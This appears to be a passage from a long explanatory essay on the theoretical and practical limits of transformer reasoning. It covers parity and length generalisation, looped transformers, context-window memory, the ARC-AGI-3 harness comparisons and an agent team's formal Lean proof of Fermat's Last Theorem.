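- If the harness keeps the whole text in a queue outside the window and adds each new token to the end, the system has as much power as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input. A window of two tokens is enough.
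- If the model can read and write external memory freely, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can.

These results assume a harness that performs only simple operations on text. If the harness can also run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, so we learn little about the model from Turing-completeness alone.

The usual reply is that brains and computers are finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a fixed number of possible states, and so does a brain, if it can reliably distinguish only finitely many patterns of activity. Neither can recognise palindromes of every length without external memory. Most people would struggle with a few dozen random letters read aloud once, whereas a million-token window can hold hundreds of thousands. A Turing machine also has a finite set of rules, and its unlimited memory comes from its tape.

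The reply succeeds against the claim that a finite-state machine cannot reason, since that claim would rule out human reasoning too. A transformer can also have far more states than the label "finite-state machine" suggests. A vending machine's states could be listed on a page, whereas the number of possible texts in a million-token window has about 5.3 million digits. Cui and colleagues observe that the number of states can grow exponentially with the available space, so a larger window or model allows much more complex behaviour even though the system remains finite.

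But the reply doesn't show that 2.2 megabytes are enough for any particular job. The laptop's memory is about 7,000 times larger, and a mathematician can go back to notebooks, papers and a library. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system wrote about 130 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 130,000 times, so nearly all of that text must have been outside the window at any moment.

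## Whether training finds the procedures that a transformer could represent

The constructions in the last two sections specify a transformer's weights by hand. In practice, weights come from training, which starts from random numbers and makes many small adjustments to reduce the error on examples. Training may never reach the weights that a construction specifies, or it may reach weights that work only for problems of the size in the training data. The ability to solve longer problems than those seen in training is called length generalisation.

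### Parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It is equivalent to the earlier cup task with only two cups. The string 10110 contains three ones, so the answer is "odd". Circuits with majority gates can count the ones, so parity lies within TC0. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one.

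In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved two results about transformers that answer in one pass. The first concerns hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Someone who knows the weights can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the heads attend mostly to those bits. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Parity depends on every remaining bit, so the model must get some long strings wrong.

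Hahn used a different argument for softmax attention because it spreads its weight over every position. Changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. But flipping one bit reverses the correct answer, so as strings get longer, the model has to give opposite answers from nearly identical vectors, and its confidence falls to chance.

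A model with low confidence can still be right every time. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at any length. It adds a start marker to the string, so *n* now includes the marker, and *k* is the number of ones:

1. The first layer averages the bits, which gives *k*/*n*.
2. Its feed-forward part marks position number *k*.
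3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their readings shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

If *n* is even, the final score is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where *c* is any positive constant. A positive score means "odd". With *c* = 1, the string 10110 gets a score of 0.042, which corresponds to a 51.1 per cent probability of "odd". At *n* = 1,000, the probability of the right answer exceeds one half by less than one in a million. Chiang and Cholak ran their network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. They also showed that layer normalisation can raise the confidence as far as one likes, provided the software leaves out a small constant that normally guards against division by zero.

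When they trained transformers on parity in the ordinary way, however, the models did not learn it.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found the same weakness in a wider comparison of transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They tested 27 artificial languages, mostly with 10,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols. The transformers did poorly on languages that require counting in cycles, as parity does, while the LSTMs handled them easily.

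Transformers could do other kinds of counting, but their accuracy depended heavily on how they represented positions. One language consists of some number of *a*'s, followed by the same number of *b*'s and then the same number of *c*'s. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, a transformer with standard position encodings scored 5.3 per cent, though it was perfect at the training lengths. Without encodings, its only information about order came from the rule that each symbol could attend to earlier symbols but not later ones. That version scored 100 per cent on the same strings, and the LSTM scored 97.8 per cent.

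### Why dependence on every bit makes training hard

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure on parity in terms of sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no problem is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity, 1 for reporting the first bit, and about 8 for majority, where a single bit matters only when the vote is close.

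To be this sensitive on long strings, a transformer needs either large weights or a layer normalisation step that greatly magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that this makes the solution fragile. Let θ be the weights of a sufficiently wide transformer that answers +1 or −1, and let Δ be a tiny random change to them. On long enough inputs *x*, the average squared change in the output *T* is at least roughly

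$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_{\theta}(x)\right)^2\right]\gtrsim\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity the right-hand side is 1, which is also the error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. So even a tiny change to the weights can ruin a perfect parity network once the strings are long enough. Majority's sensitivity grows only with the square root of *n*, so its right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the theorem predicts no such problem.

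This explains why length generalisation is so hard for parity. Training on short strings is unlikely to find exactly the right weights, and a deviation that does no harm at 20 bits can make the network fail at some greater length. Training can still solve parity at one fixed, short length. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each, and discarded those that failed. The successful parity networks became steadily more fragile as the length increased. Networks for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits were far less fragile at every length.

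The theorem describes the solutions but not how training reaches them. It also concerns very long inputs and transformers in which every position can see the whole string, unlike in models that generate text.

Writing out the steps removes most of the sensitivity because each new result depends only on the previous one and the next bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, networks that wrote out the steps were still robust at lengths of around 300.

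### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Ordinary arithmetic has some of the same sharp changes. The sum 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but changing 5,000 to 5,001 makes it 10,000, which alters every digit of the answer. Yuan and colleagues write that a network trained to make smooth approximations handles such jumps badly, and that errors can multiply when steps build on one another. If each step doubles the error, an initial error of one in a million grows to about one after 20 steps.

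Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on this kind of problem in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They chose multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and an optimisation problem, because the number of dependent steps in each is easy to control. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent. Its accuracy on the logic puzzles also fell steeply as the number of houses and clues grew.

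Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications did not solve the problem. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out solutions had much the same result. Correct answers were more common when the training data contained the same intermediate calculations, which was part of the reason the team concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from that data.

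These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment with written-out solutions still matters because the theorems about written steps guarantee only that suitable weights exist.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a similar test of models that reason at length before answering. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes

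$$2^N-1$$

moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but on the hardest puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help much.

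In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen argued that the test itself caused some of these failures. A model that must list every move may run out of tokens or cut the list short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models did well. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without anyone being left with another person's partner or guard. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the test counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but he was right that these puzzles are unsolvable.

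Token limits explain less of the Hanoi result. The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, that is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks, although the reasoning beforehand also uses tokens. Accuracy was already near zero at ten disks. LeCun's formula for compounding errors could account for much of this decline. If a model gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right, it solves eight disks 77 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent and 12 disks less than 2 per cent. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, small, independent errors can produce what looks like a sudden collapse on a graph.

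Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible river crossings, reasoning models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had difficulty at about eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

These objections don't apply to one of Apple's comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple team suspected that such river crossings are rare on the web. If so, the model's success depended more on its training data than on the number of moves.

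A harness can avoid the long list of moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model received the current position and the strategy and proposed one move, and the harness selected each move by a vote across several calls. The model did not have to discover the strategy or keep track of the whole game.

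All the models in Apple's study now have successors, so its scores don't describe the models of 2026. But GPT-6 Astra still could not pass the original test at every size, because at ten tokens per move, its output limit allows a full list of moves for 13 disks but not for 14. A failure to list the moves for 14 or more disks would therefore not show whether the model has learned the procedure.

### When written reasoning extends to longer problems

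*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can find a step-by-step procedure, at least in a very simple model with one layer and no position encodings. The model receives a chain of instructions and writes down the state after each one. The kind of instruction determines how far the model can go beyond the chain lengths it was trained on.

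In one kind of task, each instruction changes the state as a turn moves a dial with six positions. Only one turn leads from position 2 to position 5, so any two states identify the instruction between them. After training on short chains of instructions, the model can solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the longest length allowed in the setting studied.

The other kind resembles following one cup through shuffles of five cups. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move a cup from place 2 to place 4, so the states before and after an instruction no longer identify it. The resulting distractors draw attention away from the relevant instruction, and the model then generalises only to sequences up to a fixed multiple of its training length.

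Huang and colleagues proved that self-training can overcome this limit. In each round, the model solves chains twice as long as those it has learned and then trains on its own written solutions, so ten rounds increase the length about a thousandfold. The proof covers tasks that are complete for NC1, so under the usual conjecture the model learns to do something that no single pass of fixed depth could do. In experiments, small transformers showed the same difference between dials and shuffles, and self-training let them solve longer chains, as predicted.

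In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result for models with a fixed vocabulary. They used an idealised account of training that predicts fairly well which tasks transformers can generalise to longer inputs. Under this account, a model with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings can reliably extend its written reasoning to any length only if the problem is in TC0. Written steps still let the model represent solutions to harder problems, but training on short examples won't necessarily produce a solution that works on long ones.

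They identify two operations that cause trouble. One is copying an arbitrary string, because the model loses its place when the same symbols recur. The other is finding the latest of several entries about the same thing, which the Turing machine simulation in the previous section relied on.

To help with copying, Kraus and colleagues propose giving every position its own label, which they call a signpost. To avoid a search for the latest entry, they propose having the model record both the old and new values at each change. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the log shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The cell must now contain 1, whatever order the model reads the entries in, so the model can count the changes instead of searching.

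The same idea works for parity. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more label than the string has ones. The last label is the answer. This method requires the model to compare two counts, whereas the more obvious method, working through the string bit by bit, requires it to find the right bit at every step.

Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer using signposts and recorded changes can learn to simulate any Turing machine at lengths beyond those in its training data. The number of tokens the simulation uses grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. But the number of signposts must grow with the size of the problem. They calculate that half as many signposts as tokens in the window would be enough for a real model. A window of a million tokens would then call for 500,000 signposts,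 more than twice the vocabulary of 200,000 assumed in the previous section.

They tested the method on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on problems up to length 30. On parity, the usual written steps failed on longer problems, while the new format stayed reliable up to length 60. On shuffles of five objects, signposts alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes extended it further. These results come from the best three of seven training runs, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems, so a typical run may do worse.

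The format also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Kraus and colleagues gave them five worked examples in the prompt, with ordinary numbers as signposts. Accuracy generally improved on logical formulas and shuffles, especially for longer problems. Some of the gain came from the models following the instructions more consistently, since without signposts they sometimes did worse than guessing.

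### Using the same layers again

Another approach uses a different architecture, the looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If a block has *L* layers and runs *R* times, the computation is *L* × *R* layers deep but needs the weights of only *L* layers. Each run passes whole vectors to the next, rather than the single tokens that written reasoning passes on.

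*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses looped transformers to study questions that combine stored facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In an ordinary transformer, the fact about Lennon's spouse may be stored only in the early layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies Lennon. A looped transformer runs those layers again, so it can retrieve the second fact after the first.

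The first experiment used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models saw every fact in training, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared as part of a two-step question. A looped transformer that ran the same four-layer block twice could combine these facts after long training, and running the block four times made learning faster. Ordinary transformers could not combine them, even with eight layers and as much computation as the looped model.

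In another experiment, models were trained on questions that chained together up to 12 facts. A model that always used eight loops in training could answer questions with 19 facts if it ran more loops at test time, while a model trained with six loops reached only 14. Without extra loops, none of the models extended well to longer questions. Running too many loops also hurt performance. How strongly the model favored the right answer peaked and then declined, an effect known as "overthinking". The number of loops therefore has to suit the question, and the useful range in these experiments was modest.

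Two small recursive models attracted attention in 2025 for their results on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* then simplified the design to a two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. This network scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than many large language models of the time.

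It is less clear how much of this came from the recurrent architecture. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent. Replacing the model's recurrent core with an ordinary transformer of similar size gave a score within a few percentage points of that. Repeatedly revising the answer and training on many altered copies of the puzzles mattered more. The model had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on, and it could only solve puzzles of this kind.

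Evidence from language models is more limited. Kohli and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of text. The looped models were better suited to reasoning than ordinary models of the same depth, but worse at memorising facts and predicting text. This fits the design, since reusing layers adds computation but no extra parameters for storing facts.

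Geiping and colleagues trained a larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), and it did better on reasoning tasks when it ran more loops. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), and reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. Loops can thus make a small language model considerably stronger for its size, but both models are far smaller than even GPT-3, and neither experiment shows that the advantage persists at that scale.

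## Whether notes and stored results can stand in for memory

A project that lasts for days produces far more text than a context window can hold. Once the window is full, the model works with whatever the harness puts back into it, such as a summary, the model's own notes or results from a library. Whether these can replace memory depends partly on how well the model uses the text in its window.

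### Finding a passage and reasoning over everything

Earlier models often missed material in the middle of a long text. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came near the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5 could do worse with the answer in the middle than with no documents.

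Retrieval has improved a great deal since then. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100 per cent with eight such requests in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent between 512,000 and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so independent figures would carry more weight.

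A planted passage is fairly easy to find because the question describes it. Attention compares a query with every key at once, so one strong match is enough. If the right token's score is 20 higher than every other token's, then in a window of a million tokens it receives

$$\frac{e^{20}}{e^{20}+999{,}999}\approx 99.8\%$$

of the weight.

Reasoning over everything in the window is harder. Suppose a window contains 1,000 statements and the task is to find out whether any two of them contradict each other. There are 499,500 pairs, and nothing in the question resembles the two statements that matter. In other tasks, each passage determines what to look for next, so errors accumulate. A model that retrieves each passage correctly 96.3 per cent of the time would find all of 20 passages only 47 per cent of the time. At 73.8 per cent, it would succeed about once in 440 attempts. (MRCR measures how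 closely the model reproduces a text, so its scores aren't literally success rates.)

In theorem proving, looking up a lemma by name is retrieval, but the lemma that would finish a proof may share no words with the statement to be proved.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can retain what it has just learned. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

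ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, its private reasoning also stayed available from one move to the next, and compaction condensed the history when it became long. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with notes and 99.9 per cent with preserved reasoning. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

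| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Reasoning preserved and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper, costing $17,332 at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for notes alone. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved.

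Astra's notes were good. It invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans, and one entry read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But a player who doesn't yet know the rules can't tell which observations will matter later, so even careful notes may leave out something important. The fuller record is less likely to do so, and with it the model doesn't have to work out its strategy again before every move. That would explain why the amount of reasoning per move made so little difference in the right-hand column.

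OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of the moves as well.

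When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to the settings it recommends, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with it.

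A better model also gets more out of the same limited memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with notes alone, about eight times Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. So Astra learned these games better than ordinary adults, although ARC Prize stresses that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals.

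### What gets lost between windows

Both harnesses left Astra's weights unchanged and relied on a record of earlier work stored outside the model. They differed in how much of that record they returned to the model.

If a compacted summary of a debugging session omits why a repair failed, the model may try the same repair again. OpenAI acknowledges this and offers an alternative in Codex, its coding tool, where Astra keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This feature was still experimental at launch.

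The change also matters in theory. Cui and colleagues found that a system with free access to external memory is far more powerful than one that relies on compaction alone. Notes and searchable old windows give the model some of that access, if it searches in the right place.

Stored results can also be programs. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened. It could then run a rule it had discovered instead of working it out again.

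### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest test of stored results so far comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise the theorem in Lean, funded until 2029.

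Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof in 11 days. The agents were translating a known argument, but this was still an enormous job because Lean allows no gaps and Mathlib lacked much of the background theory.

Roughly, the argument is that a solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to an unusual curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's method proves that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there must be a corresponding form of a particularly simple type, but no forms of that type exist, so the equation has no solution. Each step depends on deep theorems that the agents also had to prove, at least in the cases the argument needs.

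In several early attempts that failed, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, or roughly 700,000, excluding generated boilerplate. The agents could therefore already write useful Lean, but they couldn't organise the work on this scale.

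The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had developed with his group at Columbia and other collaborators.

### How the theorem graph works

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. Each statement has its own "card", with a description in ordinary language and a formal version in Lean. Nobody can edit a statement once it is published. An agent can submit a proof or a disproof.

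A proof may also rely on statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports other statements a proof-sketch. Their example concerns an *n*-dimensional cube. If you choose one more than half of its corners, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. In four dimensions, any nine of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbours among the nine.

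The sketch for this theorem relies mainly on three lemmas about eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches certain vectors:

1. There is a matrix for the whole cube whose eigenvalues are √*n* and −√*n*, with 2ⁿ⁻¹ of each.
2. If you keep only some rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix lie within limits set by those of the original.
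3. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix cannot exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Call that largest number of neighbours Δ. Let μ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be those of the original in descending order. The smaller matrix has 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 rows, and the three lemmas combine into

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \mu_1\ \ge\ \lambda_{2^{n-1}}\ =\ \sqrt{n}$$

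The agent that writes this sketch needs the statements of the three lemmas but not their proofs. Three other agents can prove the lemmas at the same time without reading the sketch. Once they have proved the last lemma, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved.

The links between statements form a directed graph without cycles, so no theorem can depend on itself. Any agent can look up which statements are still open and pick one that would help the project. The platform's search tool uses the ordinary-language descriptions, so an agent can check whether a lemma already exists before writing a new one.

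In the Fermat project, the graph made up for the agents' lack of lasting or shared memory. It contained the project's current state, so an agent starting a new session didn't need the history, and agents could build on one another's results without ever exchanging messages. Anthropic also says that storing statements and proofs separately sped up Lean, which can otherwise take a long time to recompile files after a small change.

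### The run

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* begins on 7 August. Dozens of agents worked in parallel to write, check and prove statements. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other mathematics or Lean. The agents built on human work, using Mathlib, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, and following a published exposition of Wiles's proof.

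The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511. The pace rose from about 2,000 theorems a day to nearly 4,000. The growing library may have made later theorems easier to prove, but there may also have been more agents at work or simpler statements left to prove.

The agents had estimated that one step, in a part of the proof called the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, would take weeks. On the tenth day, one of them finished it in two hours and 16 minutes with a proof of 7,300 lines, mainly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part in a different form. To reuse that proof, the agent had to recognise that it solved a problem that looked different, which is more than looking up a stored sentence.

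Agents also checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, because a false statement could invalidate everything that depended on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that it should hold. Another agent caught the error by computing an example, before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

The last open statement was proved at 10 pm on 17 August. Within seconds, the platform marked one theorem after another as proved, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem.

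Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it imports, so this was not yet a complete check. The team recompiled every card outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Another tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement. Buzzard also compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is fair, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and how to prove it.

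Proof assistants can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look correct. Anthropic had also run its own proof of the theorem through nanoda, a separate reimplementation of Lean's core checker, which accepted every part. Two programs written separately are less likely to share a bug, so the proof is much harder to dismiss as a product of faulty software.

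### How many windows the proof would fill

The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. If a line of Lean takes 10 to 20 tokens, the proof would fill 130 to 260 context windows of a million tokens each. Without the generated boilerplate, it has 10.5 million lines and would fill 105 to 210 windows.

The agents wrote about six billion output tokens, enough to fill 6,000 windows, and the proof is only a few per cent of that. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $300,000, not counting input. Astra's price is higher for requests that fill the window. The agents used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so the real cost may have been quite different.

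Agents could not have read the whole proof at once, but they did not need to. Each theorem averages about 440 lines, or 4,400 to 8,800 tokens, and even the 7,300-line proof would take up at most 15 per cent of an agent's context window. At ten lines each, however, the 29,511 statements alone would take three to six million tokens, so an agent could not have read the full list and had to search it.

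The context window therefore limited how much an agent could consider in one step, but not the size of the finished proof. Agents could safely use a proved statement without rereading its proof because Lean had verified it. In a field without such a checker, an agent would have to trust another agent's result or go through the argument again.

### How much credit the platform deserves

DAPLab, which helped build Prove2Me, argues that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts provide some support for this, but they were not a controlled experiment in which only the platform changed.

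Chen and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. In one project, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier project with a central organiser had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines. But the earlier agents ran on an older model and worked on a different book, so Chen and colleagues say they cannot use their data to separate the effect of the platform from that of better models.

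*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes another design that works, AutoformBot. It coordinates thousands of agents through version control, the system programmers use to combine changes to shared code. It schedules tasks according to which results depend on which, and has been working on 26 textbooks. Like Prove2Me, it has a shared library and a record of dependencies, and these probably matter more than the details of either platform.

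### Stored theorems against new weights

The Fermat project seriously challenges Byrnes's 2020 claim that nobody can build far on an insight until it has entered permanent memory. As far as Anthropic reports, the model's weights did not change during the run. Yet the agents defined objects that Mathlib lacked, such as Hecke algebras and modular curves, and proved theorems about them that supported further theorems. Buzzard commented that the results of automatic formalisation are now "robust enough to be built upon". Stored theorems can evidently provide much of what Byrnes thought required new weights.

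However, a defender of Byrnes could reasonably reply that the model had learned a great deal in training about the insights behind Wiles's proof, which are about 30 years old. When one agent had to work out why the prime 5 needs special care at a certain step, it pieced the reason together from what it recalled of Wiles's paper and a later exposition. So the main ideas were already in the weights, and the graph mostly stored their formal versions. Building a comparable theory around concepts that appear nowhere in the training data would be a harder test.

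The finished proof also has flaws one might expect from workers who share results but don't learn from one another's experience. Claude assessed it about two weeks later and found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A mathematician who kept needing the same lemma would probably notice and put it in one place. The duplication is partly due to the platform's design, since agents proved each card in isolation and didn't share the minor lemmas inside a proof.

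The duplication makes the proof harder to maintain. When the team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, it had to change 26 per cent of the proof files. Many of the major theorems also hold only in the special cases this proof requires, so other mathematicians can't use them as general results. Buzzard's unfinished project aims for general theorems that people can read and reuse. The agents' library was good enough for this proof, but it is a poor substitute for a well-organised theory.

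Prove2Me has a discussion channel where agents can share lessons as well as theorems. In one project, an agent disproved a statement another had proposed, and the proposer corrected it by adding a missing condition. Exchanges like this pass on some experience in writing, but Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how such agents could learn continually from one another.

### Putting new knowledge into the weights

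Researchers are also trying to let models learn after training, but as of late 2026 this is mostly experimental. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes deployed language models as "largely static". The main obstacle is that new training can damage what a model has already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

The sleep framework, by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, tries to avoid this by separating use from learning. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the cycle:

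1. While awake, the model takes in text and holds new information in fast, short-term memory.
2. It then stops taking input and activates spare components, called low-rank experts, in parts of the network that change slowly. It trains these to reproduce what the short-term memory contains.
3. It clears the short-term memory so that it can use the space again.
4. In a stage that the researchers call dreaming, it generates examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on the ones that it keeps.

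"Low-rank" means that each change to the network is the product of two narrow matrices. A full matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 change needs only 131,072. New facts therefore have some parameters of their own and don't have to overwrite old ones.

In one experiment, a model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages. Ordinary further training made it forget the earlier languages, while the sleep method caused almost no loss. The researchers also report that the sleep method was better than ordinary training at absorbing facts from documents, and they tested recall with up to ten million tokens. These are laboratory tests, and the mathematical experiment used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

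The method grew out of Titans and Hope, two earlier memory architectures from the same line of research. Hope has a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds, so that fast blocks can hold recent information and slow blocks can hold lasting knowledge. The sleep phase sets when information moves from the fast blocks to the slow ones. These designs keep memory inside the network, whereas a harness keeps it in external files.

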